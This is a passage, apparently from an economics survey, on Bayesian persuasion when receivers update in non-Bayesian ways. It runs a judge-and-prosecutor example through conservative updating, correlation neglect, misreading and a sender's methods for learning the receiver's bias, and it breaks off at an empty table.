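*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) goes further and makes every experiment private. The sender chooses which results to show the receiver but can't forge them. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 3 from adopting a bad one, so she adopts only if the product is at least 75% likely to be good. Suppose half of sellers can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on.

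In equilibrium, the seller uses a test that every good product passes and a bad product passes one time in five. He repeats it as often as he can and shows one pass if he gets any. Taken at face value, a pass means the product is 83% likely to be good. But a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time, so the correct probability is 75%, and the buyer just barely adopts.

She is right to discount the result, but doing so leaves her no better off than if the seller could commit. Her average payoff is 0 in both cases. Discounting does prevent an average loss of 0.25. If she took passes at face value, the seller could switch to a test that a bad product passes one time in three, and half of bad products would then get through.

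Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who always has at least one experiment, and who cares only about the receiver's action, can always get his full-commitment payoff. They and Dai and colleagues make different assumptions about how the receiver interprets unexpected evidence, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem lets her draw any conclusion from evidence she did not expect, even one that the evidence rules out. If the sender unexpectedly proved that the state was good, she could respond as if it were bad, so he would have no reason to look for the proof. Dai and colleagues require her to accept proof, which is more plausible. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they need the same condition as Dai and colleagues for this kind of sender.

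### Conservative receivers when nobody can commit

When a sender can neither commit nor prove anything, economists call his messages cheap talk. He can still convey some information if his interests partly match the receiver's. In the standard game, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver picks a number and loses the square of its distance from the state. The sender wants her number to exceed the state by a fixed amount, b, and loses the square of its distance from that target.

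Lee, Lim and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with prior-biased inferences*, study a receiver in this setting whose beliefs stay too close to her prior. They find that the two players' combined welfare can exceed its maximum without the bias. They attribute the gain to the receiver responding less strongly to the sender's messages, while the content of those messages stays intact. When the bias is strong enough, direct communication does at least as well as any more elaborate way of passing messages.

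Applying the linear conservative rule to the standard game gives the receiver's own share. Suppose b = 0.3, and the sender can say either "below 0.1" or "above 0.1". A Bayesian who believed him would pick 0.05 or 0.55. If the state is 0.05, the sender wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.55, so he exaggerates. No message can be informative when his bias is this large, so the Bayesian ignores him, and her average loss is 0.083.

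A conservative receiver with α = 0.5 would pick 0.275 or 0.525. The sender who wants 0.35 now prefers 0.275, so he tells the truth. The receiver responds too weakly to his message, but she learns something from it, and her average loss falls to 0.066. Her choices average 0.5 whatever α is, so the sender's average loss is always b² more than hers, and both gain equally.

The table gives the receiver's average loss in the most informative equilibrium.

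| Sender's bias, b | Bayesian | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.066 |

With an unbiased sender, conservatism only hurts the receiver, since a Bayesian would learn the state exactly. With a moderately biased sender, mild conservatism helps and strong conservatism hurts. With a strongly biased sender, only strong conservatism helps. Conservatism can't help the judge, because a prosecutor who can't commit still has no reason to tell her the truth.

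Uncertainty about whether the sender is informed can also sometimes raise the receiver's welfare in cheap talk, as Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) show in *Bayesian Bullshit*. Their "bullshitter" is a sender who does not know the state.

### Whether people believe in commitment

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tests whether people respond to commitment in an experiment with 384 New York University undergraduates. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. This is the judge's problem with a prior of 1/3.

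The sender first announced how often he would send each message for each colour. He then saw the ball's colour and could secretly revise his plan. The receiver saw the announced plan and a message, which followed that plan with a known probability of 20%, 80% or 100%. The sender could lie in half the treatments, and in the others he could only report the true colour or send a blank message. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

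In theory, a sender who can lie persuades nobody unless the announced plan binds him at least half the time. The same formula gives a threshold of 4/7 for the judge, whose prior is 0.30. On average, receivers took the sender's level of commitment into account, broadly as the theory predicts. When the plan always bound the sender, they guessed red more often if the plan made a "red" message stronger evidence. When it bound him only 20% of the time, the strength of that evidence under the announced plan made little difference to their guesses.

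Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses a Bayesian would make to measure how much information senders provided. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal everything.

| Chance that the announced plan binds | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
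| Sender can only hide: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only hide: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed what senders revealed in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to "commitment blindness", in which senders plan as if they had no power to commit. When senders could lie and the plan bound them 80% of the time, about 30% of strategies showed this blindness. These senders planned to say "red" whatever the ball, which gave receivers no information and persuaded almost nobody. When senders could only hide the colour, about a third of strategies showed the same blindness, but here it led senders to plan to reveal every red ball, although they could have gained by committing to hide some. The experiment doesn't show whether such senders misunderstood commitment, misjudged receivers or found the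 planning stage too complicated.

A doubting judge would get no benefit from a commitment-blind prosecutor, because he would not make his scheme more honest to win her over.

Receivers also varied widely. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) examines a simpler version with two messages and full commitment. When the correct probability of red was at least 1/2, receivers guessed red only 57% of the time, and some guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive. Most seemed to follow a personal threshold for guessing red. About a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of a Bayesian's, while others demanded too much evidence or too little. A high threshold could come from conservatism, distrust of the commitment or plain caution, and this analysis doesn't separate them. Disbelief would have been correct only in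 the treatment where the sender could lie and the plan bound him just 20% of the time, yet every receiver there who departed from the Bayesian pattern was too easily persuaded.

Receivers' reluctance made it worthwhile for senders to reveal more than the theory recommends for a Bayesian audience. With full commitment and the freedom to lie, the sender's best plan against these receivers had a correlation of 0.60. Under that plan, the sender would admit that a blue ball was blue about 63% of the time, compared with 50% in theory. The average sender instead revealed less than the theory recommends, with a correlation of 0.34.

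### Whether a harder audience gets more information

Fréchette and colleagues tested the mechanism behind all these protective errors more directly in an additional treatment with 72 participants. The sender had full commitment and could lie. They cut the receiver's reward for correctly guessing red to 67 cents and left the reward for blue at $2, so a Bayesian should guess red only if its probability is at least 3/4, instead of 1/2. They also raised the sender's reward to $3 per red guess to keep his expected equilibrium earnings the same.

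In theory, the sender should respond by admitting to a blue ball 5/6 of the time, up from 1/2. Fréchette and colleagues measured information as the gap between a Bayesian's average belief in red when the ball was red and when it was blue. This gap rose from 0.30 to 0.42, a statistically significant increase. Senders therefore revealed more to a more demanding audience, but the increase was only about a third of the predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.63. A sizeable minority used plans that would have suited the old threshold but were too uninformative to persuade a Bayesian with the new one.

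This is good evidence that a higher threshold leads the sender to reveal more information, though the threshold came from payoffs that the experimenters set. A sender who faces a doubting or conservative receiver has to work out her threshold for himself, so he might adjust even less.

### Two separate mistakes

A receiver who distrusts the sender's promise can reach the same verdicts as one who under-reacts to evidence, but the first is mistaken about what the sender is doing and the second about how to combine probabilities. In *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, Guan separates these strategic and probabilistic errors by asking receivers for their beliefs at several stages of a persuasion game. Guan finds that the two kinds are similar in size, largely unrelated, and stable across settings.

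Geng and Guan's *Online Appendix for Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors* describes an experiment in which a persuader chooses between a more accurate and a less accurate signal about the colour of a box. Choosing the less accurate one should itself make the receiver suspicious. The receiver reports her belief before she learns of his choice, after she learns of it, and again after she sees the signal. The first change in her belief shows how well she reasons about his motives, and the second shows how well she handles probabilities. Receivers who had taken a probability or statistics course made smaller probabilistic errors on average, but their strategic errors were no smaller.

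The receivers' strategic error here is that they aren't suspicious enough of the persuader's choice. The doubting judge makes the opposite mistake, so these results aren't evidence that her error is common. They do suggest that a receiver who under-reacts to evidence isn't necessarily more suspicious of the person who supplies it.

The probabilistic errors also complicate the case for under-reaction. Geng and Guan estimated how much weight receivers gave to the signal and to the belief they held just before it, where a Bayesian gives each a weight of 1. Receivers did under-react to the signal, giving it weights from 0.60 to 0.88 across the four settings, but they gave their earlier belief even less weight, from 0.17 to 0.47. In the judge's case, underweighting the prior would matter more than underweighting the evidence. If she gave the evidence a weight of 0.7 and her prior a weight of 0.4,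 she would give far too little weight to the fact that most defendants are innocent. She would convict once the correct probability of guilt reached 41%, and the prosecutor's best scheme would leave her right only 57% of the time.

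## When the same traits leave the receiver worse off

A low prior, weak updating and unfounded doubt all helped the judge by making it harder for the prosecutor to convince her of guilt. Errors of the same kinds can also make her easier to convince. Even the errors that protect her from the prosecutor can leave her worse off when the evidence comes from someone with no stake in the verdict.

### Errors that favor the sender

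Suppose the judge's prior of guilt is 0.40 instead of the correct 0.30. She believes that 60 of every 100 defendants are innocent, so she will convict on a "guilty" report as long as no more than 40 of those 60, or two thirds, receive one. In fact 70 are innocent, so a prosecutor who reports two thirds of them as guilty gets about 47 convicted. She also convicts the 30 guilty defendants, and only 53% of her verdicts are correct. Without the prosecutor she would have acquitted everyone and been right 70% of the time.

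Over-reacting to evidence also leaves the judge worse off. Under Grether's rule, a judge who raises the likelihood ratio to a power of 1/2 gets 87% of verdicts right. If the power is 2, the prosecutor can report 65% of innocent defendants as guilty, and the judge gets 54% of verdicts right.

The customer deciding whether to buy from a firm can also err in either direction. In an example from de Clippel and Zhang, her expected quality after any message is a weighted average of the correct expected quality and a fixed number that reflects her feelings about the brand. As before, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and her outside option is worth 0.6. The table shows her true payoff when the fixed number is 0.2, which counts against the product, and when it is 0.8, which counts in its favor.

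| Weight on the fixed figure | True payoff, pulled towards 0.2 | True payoff, pulled towards 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With a weight of 1/3, the customer who dislikes the brand buys exactly when she should. The customer who likes it buys every time, even if the firm's message contains no information. An empty message leaves the correct expected quality at 0.5, but she averages that with 0.8 and gets 0.6, just enough for her to buy. She would not have bought without a message, because her bias only affects how she interprets what the firm sends. The no-harm result for conservative receivers doesn't apply to her because it relied on the prior favoring her default action, whereas her bias pulls her toward a belief that favors buying.

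Whether it is safer for a judge to overestimate or underestimate guilt depends on who is trying to persuade her. Suppose 60% of defendants are guilty and the judge thinks 40% are. Against a prosecutor, this mistake raises her accuracy from 60% to 73%. Against a defence lawyer, it lowers her accuracy from 60% to 40%, because she acquits everyone even if he offers no evidence. A Bayesian judge with the correct prior would require some evidence from him before acquitting anyone.

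Pessimism also exposes the judge to the kind of adversary that von Beringe and Whitmeyer study, one who designs her choices instead of her information. They point out that, with two states and two messages, a receiver with the wrong prior always over-reacts to one of the messages. The pessimistic judge over-reacts to the message that suggests innocence. If her prior is 0.20 when it should be 0.30, a test result that should lower her belief in guilt to 15% lowers it to about 9%. She would then accept a bet that pays her 1 if the defendant is innocent and costs her 8 if he is guilty, and she would lose 0.35 on average.

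### Misreading a report without knowing it

*Misinterpreted Persuasion* (Sun, 2024) studies a receiver who sometimes mistakes one message for another. Suppose the judge misreads one in ten "innocent" reports as "guilty". If she knows this, she discounts what she reads, so the prosecutor has to report slightly fewer innocent defendants as guilty. She is then right 70% of the time, the same as a judge who never misreads. If she doesn't know, the prosecutor keeps his usual scheme, she convicts four of the 40 defendants he reports as innocent, and her accuracy falls to 66%.

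Misreading in the other direction doesn't make her worse off. If she takes one in ten "guilty" reports for "innocent", she acquits six people she would otherwise have convicted. Half of them are guilty and half are innocent, so she is still right 70% of the time. Sun proves more generally that when misreading is infrequent in the two-state, two-action problem, the receiver is worse off only if her misreading favors the sender and she is unaware of it.

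A judge is worse off when she overlooks false "guilty" reports. The judge who doubts the prosecutor's promise makes the opposite mistake of allowing for false "guilty" reports that never occur, and this helps her.

Sun applies the model to confirmation bias, which he treats as a tendency to misread messages that conflict with what one already believes, so which messages a person misreads depends on their prior. If the judge's prior is below 0.25, it is closer to the belief she would hold after an "innocent" report, so she sometimes misreads "guilty" reports and loses nothing. At 0.30, her prior is closer to the belief she would hold after a "guilty" report, so she misreads "innocent" reports and is worse off if she doesn't realise it. On this account, confirmation bias does the most harm to people who were already close to doing what the sender wanted.

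### Why senders cannot rank biases across all problems

Any one way of updating is unlikely to make a receiver harder to exploit in every decision she faces, because De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two updating rules can be ranked for every sender. Their theorem covers rules in which the receiver's belief depends only on the Bayesian posterior and different posteriors lead to different beliefs.

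For any two such rules, the proof constructs one sender who prefers the first rule and another who prefers the second. Suppose the Bayesian judge and the conservative judge with α = 0.5 have a third option, ordering a retrial, and their payoffs make them choose it only when they think guilt is exactly 50% likely. The Bayesian judge is correct when he holds that belief, but when the conservative judge holds it, the correct probability is 70%.

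One sender gains 1 from a retrial if the defendant is guilty and loses 1.5 if the defendant is innocent. On average, he gains 0.25 from each retrial the conservative judge orders. He would lose 0.25 from each one the Bayesian judge ordered, so he would not try to persuade her. A second sender gains 1 if the defendant is innocent and loses 0.7 if the defendant is guilty. He expects to gain 0.15 from each retrial with the Bayesian judge and lose 0.19 from each with the conservative one, so he prefers the Bayesian judge.

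Any two rules in the class must produce different beliefs after some piece of evidence, and de Clippel and Zhang use that difference to construct a similar pair of senders. If one of the receivers can never reach the belief in question, she never takes the action the sender wants, which makes the construction even easier.

These problems are contrived, since few real decisions depend on holding one exact belief. When the two rules differ only in how conservative they are, the senders also have to care about the state. The theorem ranks receivers by what the sender gets, and in problems like Abe's we can't infer from that who loses. But it does rule out the simplest claim for a protective bias, that every sender would rather face someone without it.

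### Counting one report several times

The theorem does not cover receivers whose beliefs depend on how the sender divides up the evidence. The most important error of this kind is correlation neglect, in which the receiver understands each report on its own but treats the reports as independent. A receiver who reads the same rumour in three newspapers may count it as three pieces of evidence even if all three relied on one source. De Clippel and Zhang note that a sender never does worse against such a receiver than against a Bayesian, because he can always send a single report, which she interprets correctly.

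The prosecutor can exploit her by arranging for several witnesses to repeat one report. A judge who counts the report twice responds exactly like the over-reacting judge with a power of 2, and gets 54% of verdicts right. With three copies she gets 47% right, and with ten, 36%. As the number of copies grows, her accuracy approaches 30%, the same as that of a judge who convicts everyone.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that a sender with enough reports can make a receiver who neglects correlation believe almost anything he chooses in each state, with a probability as close to 1 as he likes. In their example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a malicious sender wants the receiver to be at least two thirds sure of whichever state is false. With one report, he can do this a third of the time.

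Repeating the report lets the persuader achieve the same effect with weaker evidence. With two copies, he succeeds 41% of the time. But repetition alone can never raise his success rate above 50%, because a report points to state 1 only if it is more common when the state is 1.

He gets around this limit by making the reports disagree. Suppose there are three reports, each of which is right two thirds of the time. When the state is 1, he arranges for all three to read "1" half the time, and for two to read "0" and one to read "1" the other half. Each report is still right two thirds of the time. A receiver who sees two reports of "0" and one of "1" cancels the "1" against one "0" and is left with a single "0", so she thinks state 0 is two thirds likely. He does the reverse when the state is 0, so he fools her half the time. A receiver who knew how he coordinated the reports would learn the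 truth every time, since two reports of "0" and one of "1" can occur only when the state is 1.

With ten reports, each right 60% of the time, the sender can fool the receiver two thirds of the time. When the state is 1, he can arrange for all ten to say "1" a third of the time and for only four to say "1" the rest of the time. If she thinks the reports are independent, she expects about six to be right, so she takes four "1"s and six "0"s as evidence that the state is 0. With more reports, each can be weaker, and the sender has more freedom to choose how they combine.

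Levy and colleagues present this as a worst case. The sender can commit to any pattern of reports and send as many as he needs, and the receiver suspects no correlation between them. A receiver who allowed for even part of the correlation would be harder to fool. Still, several experiments have found that people neglect correlation, and someone who is cautious about single reports may still do so. As Azrieli and Das observe, this receiver is an ordinary Bayesian when she gets only one message, so testing how she reacts to single pieces of evidence would not reveal the problem.

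### The cost with honest sources

Most evidence is produced without regard to the receiver's threshold. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge gets honestly reported results from a forensic test that flags all 30 of them and 20 of the 70 innocent defendants. A flagged defendant is guilty with probability 0.60, and a cleared defendant is certainly innocent. A Bayesian judge convicts everyone the test flags and is right 80% of the time.

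The conservative judge with α = 0.5 moves only halfway from 0.30 to 0.60, so her belief reaches 0.45 and she acquits everyone. She is right 70% of the time, the same as she would be without the laboratory's test. She gets 10 fewer verdicts right per hundred cases than a Bayesian would here, but 17 more when she faces the prosecutor. If she can't adjust her conservatism to the source, it makes her more accurate than a Bayesian overall only when more than about 37% of her cases come from strategic senders who know how she updates.

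The break-even share depends on how conservative she is. The gains and losses below are relative to a Bayesian judge, in correct verdicts per hundred cases.

| Responsiveness α | Gain against the prosecutor | Loss with the honest test | Share of strategic sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 0 | Any |
| 2/3 | 10 | 0 | Any |
| 0.5 | 17.1 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 22.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 2/7 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
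| Below 2/7 | 0 | 10 | Never pays |

Mild conservatism doesn't hurt her with this particular test, because a 60% chance of guilt is still enough to convince her. Once she is too conservative to be convinced by 60%, further conservatism does no more harm with the honest test and keeps increasing her gain against the prosecutor, until she becomes impossible to persuade.

A different test would change the figures. Conservatism doesn't harm the judge with α = 0.5 if the test result makes guilt at least 70% likely, or if it leaves guilt less than 50% likely, since a Bayesian would acquit then too. The worst honest test for her is one whose positive results make guilt just under 70% likely. It is almost identical to the test the prosecutor would design for her, except that she acquits instead of convicting, so she loses almost exactly as much from conservatism here as she gains from it against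 the prosecutor. In this example, the break-even share can approach half but never exceed it, provided she can be persuaded at all.

The pessimistic judge faces the same problem. With a prior of 0.20, she puts guilt at 47% after a positive test and acquits. She gains 12.5 verdicts per hundred against the prosecutor, so she needs about 44% of her sources to be strategic. The judge who doubts the prosecutor's promise may avoid this problem, because she can distrust prosecutors and still trust laboratories. But if she doubts every source, then with λ = 0.7 she also puts guilt below 50% after a positive test and acquits every defendant.

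Some harm of this kind is almost unavoidable when the receiver departs from Bayes' rule. Whitmeyer considers every rule in which her belief depends only on the Bayesian posterior. He proves that under nearly all the non-Bayesian rules, she would do better in some decision with a less informative source than a more informative one. The only exception, which arises when there are two states, is a form of aversion to beliefs close to certainty.

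The share of real sources that are strategic varies by setting. For news, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argue that misinformation is so rare that persuading people to reject it can do little good. They simulated a score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Raising trust in reliable sources improved the score much more than reducing belief in misinformation. The simulation isn't designed to capture the judge's gain, which comes from a sender improving his evidence for a harder audience, but it does suggest that general distrust is harmful where most sources are honest.

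Under-reaction can leave a receiver worse off when the source has nothing to gain, as an experiment with professional radiologists shows. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists predictions from an AI system. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, although information about the context of the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they had seen for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance. The AI system was not adjusting its predictions to win the radiologists over, so their caution had no offsetting benefit.

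### When the receiver's model of the world is wrong

All these losses depend on the assumption that the Bayesian judge understands what the evidence means. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows, in a setting without a persuader, that conservatism can improve learning when the judge misunderstands the evidence.

In one of their examples, an event happens two thirds of the time, but the learner considers only two possibilities, that it happens three quarters of the time or one quarter. After enough observations, a Bayesian becomes certain of three quarters, the closer of the two, and keeps making slightly wrong predictions forever. A learner who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer after each observation, and a smaller part each time, never becomes certain of either. Her beliefs settle at 5/6 on the first possibility and 1/6 on the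 second, so she gives the event its true probability of two thirds.

The Bayesian draws every conclusion her model supports, including those that follow only from its mistakes. The conservative learner ends up with the best mixture of the possibilities she considered, which can be right even when each possibility is wrong. Bervoets and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep, a mistake like that of the company that overlooked the link between sustainability and profit. A Bayesian with this model never learns the true pattern, but the conservative learner comes to predict it correctly, because averaging several patterns in which diet and sleep are unrelated can produce one in which they are related.

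The advantage is less secure when the receiver wants to know which state is true, as a judge does. Suppose a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state, but she believes it appears 10% of the time in that state and 90% of the time in the other. A Bayesian learner becomes certain of the wrong state, while a conservative learner eventually gives the true state a probability of 7/24, or about 0.29. If she instead believes the signal appears 90% of the time in the true state, her model is still wrong, but she correctly treats the signal as evidence for that state. The Bayesian then becomes certain of the truth, while the conservative learner stops at 17/24, or about 0.71. Conservatism would therefore make the judge's belief more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. With an action threshold of 0.50, it would not change her verdict, which would be wrong in the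 first case and right in the second.

The result also requires a particular kind of conservatism. The learner has to become less responsive as evidence accumulates, but not so quickly that she stops learning. Benjamin's 2019 review of experiments finds that people under-react more when they have seen more evidence. If the learner's responsiveness stays constant, her beliefs may never settle, although if it is low enough, they stay close to the best mixture most of the time. Under-reacting by raising the likelihood ratio to a power below 1 protects the judge from the prosecutor, but Bervoets and colleagues show that in this setting a learner who does so becomes certain of the same wrong answer as a Bayesian.

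## Whether the sender knows the bias, and how he can learn it

So far the prosecutor has known exactly how the judge reacts to evidence. Suppose instead that he mistakes the conservative judge with α = 0.5 for a Bayesian. He uses his usual scheme, in which a "guilty" report makes guilt 50% likely. The report raises her belief only from 0.30 to 0.40, so she acquits. He never wins a case, and she is right 70% of the time, the same as without him. If he knew her α, he would choose a scheme in which a "guilty" report makes guilt 70% likely, and she would be right 87% of the time.

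So the judge gains from her conservatism only if the prosecutor knows about it. The knowledge lets him win cases he would otherwise lose, but it doesn't change how she updates, and he still has to give her the stronger evidence. Anticipating a bias is not the same as undoing it. (Whether he could undo it, for instance by wearing her down with a sequence of messages, is a separate question.)

Even a tiny bias defeats the mistaken prosecutor, because his usual scheme raises an unbiased judge's belief only just enough to convict. A judge with α = 0.99 reaches a belief of 0.498 after a "guilty" report and acquits. A pessimistic judge with a prior of 0.20 reaches 0.37 and also acquits.

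When the judge's error favors the prosecutor, she does worse if he knows about it. The judge who over-reacts by squaring the likelihood ratio gets 70% of verdicts right under the usual scheme, but only 54% once the prosecutor learns how she reacts. She would therefore like to hide her bias, unlike the conservative judge, who would like him to know about hers.

### When a conservative receiver has something to hide

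With more than two actions, even a conservative receiver may do better if the sender misjudges her. Pan and colleagues show this with the three-action problem described earlier, in which the good state has a probability of 0.1 and the sender prefers the bold action to the moderate one. If he assumes the receiver is Bayesian, he sends a favourable message one time in five, and the good state then has a probability of 0.5 given that message.

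If α = 0.2, that message raises her belief only to 0.18. She needs 0.20 even for the moderate action, so she keeps her default and earns 0. A sender who knows her α aims for the moderate action instead, and she earns 1/3 on average.

If α = 1/3, the mistaken sender's message raises her belief to 0.23, and she takes the moderate action. She would have taken it even if the message had made the good state only 40% likely, so he has given her more evidence than she needed. She earns 0.30, compared with 0.25 when the sender knows her α and aims for exactly 40%.

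The same calculation for other values of α shows how narrow the second case is:

| Responsiveness α | Her payoff if he thinks she is Bayesian | Her payoff if he knows α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 (moderate action) | 2.00 (bold action) |
| 4/9 | 0.30 (moderate) | 5.40 (bold) |
| 0.4 | 0.30 (moderate) | 0.21 (moderate) |
| 1/3 | 0.30 (moderate) | 0.25 (moderate) |
| 1/4 | 0.30 (moderate) | 0.30 (moderate) |
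| 1/5 | 0 (default) | 0.33 (moderate) |
| 1/9 | 0 (default) | 0.40 (moderate) |

She gains from his ignorance only when α is between 1/4 and 4/9. In that range nobody could persuade her to take the bold action, but the mistaken sender tries anyway, and his evidence is more than enough for the moderate one. Below 1/4, his evidence isn't enough for either action. At 4/9 and above, he could have persuaded her to take the bold action with a much stronger case, and she would have gained far more from it than from the one he made.

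### One scheme for many judges

A prosecutor may know that some judges are conservative without knowing which. Suppose a share p of judges are Bayesian and the rest have α = 0.5, and he has to use the same scheme for all of them. If his incriminating evidence makes guilt 50% likely, only the Bayesians convict, and he wins 60p cases in a hundred. If it makes guilt 70% likely, all the judges convict, and he wins 42.9 in a hundred. The stronger evidence is better for him when p is below 0.71.

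The Bayesian judges then benefit from their colleagues' conservatism, because they see reports designed for someone harder to convince. They get 87% of verdicts right instead of 70%. But if p is above 0.71, too few judges are conservative for the prosecutor to try to persuade them. The conservative judges then acquit everyone and are right 70% of the time, the same as the Bayesians, so they gain nothing from their bias.

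de Clippel and Zhang show that the graphical method from the standard model still finds the sender's best scheme when he is unsure which updating rule he faces. He assigns a probability to each rule and, for every Bayesian posterior, plots his average payoff across the rules. Suppose he thinks every α from 2/7 to 1 is equally likely. His best target is then a posterior of about 0.82, which persuades every judge whose α is above 0.39. These judges make up 86% of the total and are right 93% of the time. The others acquit everyone.

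If the sender could learn each judge's α and give each a separate scheme, his conviction rate would rise from 32% to 48%. The judges' average accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%. The most conservative judges would gain, because he would now find them worth persuading. The more responsive ones would lose the benefit of evidence designed for more stubborn judges.

A prosecutor can't easily run a different investigation for each judge, but the online marketplace in Pan and colleagues' example could send each merchant a different fraud warning. It sees whether a merchant ships the order or asks for more verification, and can record each choice. An advisor that can track and tailor in this way could take away what responsive receivers gain from being in a crowd.

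### Leaving a margin for error

The prosecutor could allow for the judge's bias instead of learning it. De Clippel and Zhang consider a prosecutor who expects the judge's belief to fall within ε of the correct one and wants to win wherever in that range it falls. He aims for a posterior of 0.50 + ε. With ε = 0.05, he wins 54.5% of cases instead of 60%, and the judge is right 75.5% of the time. She benefits even if she is a perfect Bayesian, because he guards against mistakes she might make.

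Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, allow for any behaviour that is nearly optimal, whatever causes it. They show that a small margin is usually enough to guarantee the sender almost his full payoff. This holds when each of the receiver's actions is the only best one in some state, as conviction is when the defendant is guilty. They also show that, under the same condition, slight mistakes can't help the sender much, even if every mistake favours him.

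Without this condition, the sender can lose his entire payoff. In Chen and Lin's counterexample, two states are equally likely. The receiver gains 1 if she takes one action in the second state and nothing otherwise, while the sender gains 1 only if she takes the other action in the first state. If he reveals the state and she breaks ties in his favor, he earns 1/2. But the action he wants is never strictly better for her, so she might never take it, and he cannot add a margin to ensure that she does.

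These results apply to small errors, but the judge with α = 0.5 makes a large one. After the report designed for her, she holds a belief of 0.50 when the correct probability is 0.70. To be sure of persuading every judge at least as responsive as she is, a prosecutor has to aim for a correct probability of 0.70 with all of them. If the judge turns out to be Bayesian, he loses 17 convictions in every hundred cases by doing this, so he has a good reason to learn the judge's bias.

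### Testing for the bias

The sender can learn the receiver's bias from her verdicts. In *Bias Detection via Signaling*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) try to measure a receiver's conservatism from her actions, without seeing her beliefs. They want to diagnose the bias rather than persuade her. They suggest, for example, that someone combining several experts' opinions could use the measurements to correct for each expert's bias.

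To test whether α is above or below 0.5, the prosecutor designs a "guilty" report that would leave a judge with an α of exactly 0.5 indifferent between convicting and acquitting. In the running example, the report has to make guilt 70% likely. If the actual judge convicts, her α is at least 0.5, and if she acquits, it is at most 0.5. He learns nothing from an "innocent" report, because she would acquit whatever her α. He therefore repeats the scheme until it produces a "guilty" report, which takes 2.3 cases on average.

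Chen and colleagues prove that no procedure is faster for a single test like this, even one that changes the scheme as results come in. To estimate α more closely, the prosecutor can run a series of tests, each at the middle of the remaining range. Each test takes between 1.7 and 3.3 cases on average, so six tests take about 10 to 20 cases and narrow α to a range about 0.01 wide.

In some problems, the sender can learn about the receiver's bias whichever message arrives. Suppose an investor thinks an asset is equally likely to rise or fall. She holds it by default, buys more if she thinks a rise is at least 70% likely, and sells if she thinks it is at most 30% likely. A message that makes a rise either 90% or 10% likely would leave an investor with α = 0.5 on one of those thresholds, so her response to either message shows whether her α is above or below 0.5.

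In other settings, no test works. The prosecutor can't tell a judge with α = 0.2 from one with α = 0.1, because both would acquit even after conclusive proof of guilt. He could tell them apart in a court where 45% of defendants are guilty, because tests there work for any α down to 0.09.

Chen and colleagues assume that the tester knows the receiver's prior and payoffs. They conjecture that testing becomes impossible if both are private. The judges in earlier sections illustrate the difficulty, because a conservative judge, a pessimistic judge and one who doubts the prosecutor's promise can all stop convicting at the same point. A tester therefore can't tell from their verdicts which error each one makes.

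The prosecutor may only need to find the point at which the judge stops convicting on his reports, without knowing why she stops there. Pan and colleagues rely on this in an extension where the sender knows neither the bias α nor the true prior. With two states and two actions, the prosecutor can search directly for the largest share of innocent defendants he can report as guilty while she still convicts. He would need to know the reason for that limit only to predict how she would react in a different kind of case.

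### Learning without losing many cases

A prosecutor can lose a conviction by testing the judge. Pan and colleagues study how he can learn α while losing as few convictions as possible.

Pan and colleagues' method relies on the fact that overestimating the receiver's α hurts the sender much more than underestimating it. If he underestimates it, he gives her stronger evidence than she needs. She still convicts, and he only misses a few innocent defendants whom he could have added to the "guilty" group. If he overestimates it, his evidence falls short and he loses every case. Pan and colleagues compare him to a seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay. The seller loses a little money if his price is slightly too low, but he loses the sale if it is slightly too high.

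Testing the middle of the range each time would overestimate α about as often as it underestimates it. Their "safe exploration" algorithm instead starts at the stubborn end of the range and moves up in equal steps:

1. Start with every α at which persuasion is possible, which is 2/7 to 1 for the judge, and a step size of 1/2.
2. Test the value one step above the bottom of the range, repeating the scheme designed for that α until it produces a "guilty" report.
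3. If she convicts, her α is at least that high, so move up another step and test again.
4. If she acquits, her α lies between the last two values. Make that the new range, square the step size and start again from the bottom.
5. If the next step would go past the top of the range without an acquittal, keep the part above the last value that worked, and square the step size in the same way.
6. When the range is narrower than one divided by the total number of cases, stop testing and use the scheme for the bottom of the range from then on.

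For the judge with α = 0.5, this goes as follows:

| Step size | Values of α tested | Her verdicts | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
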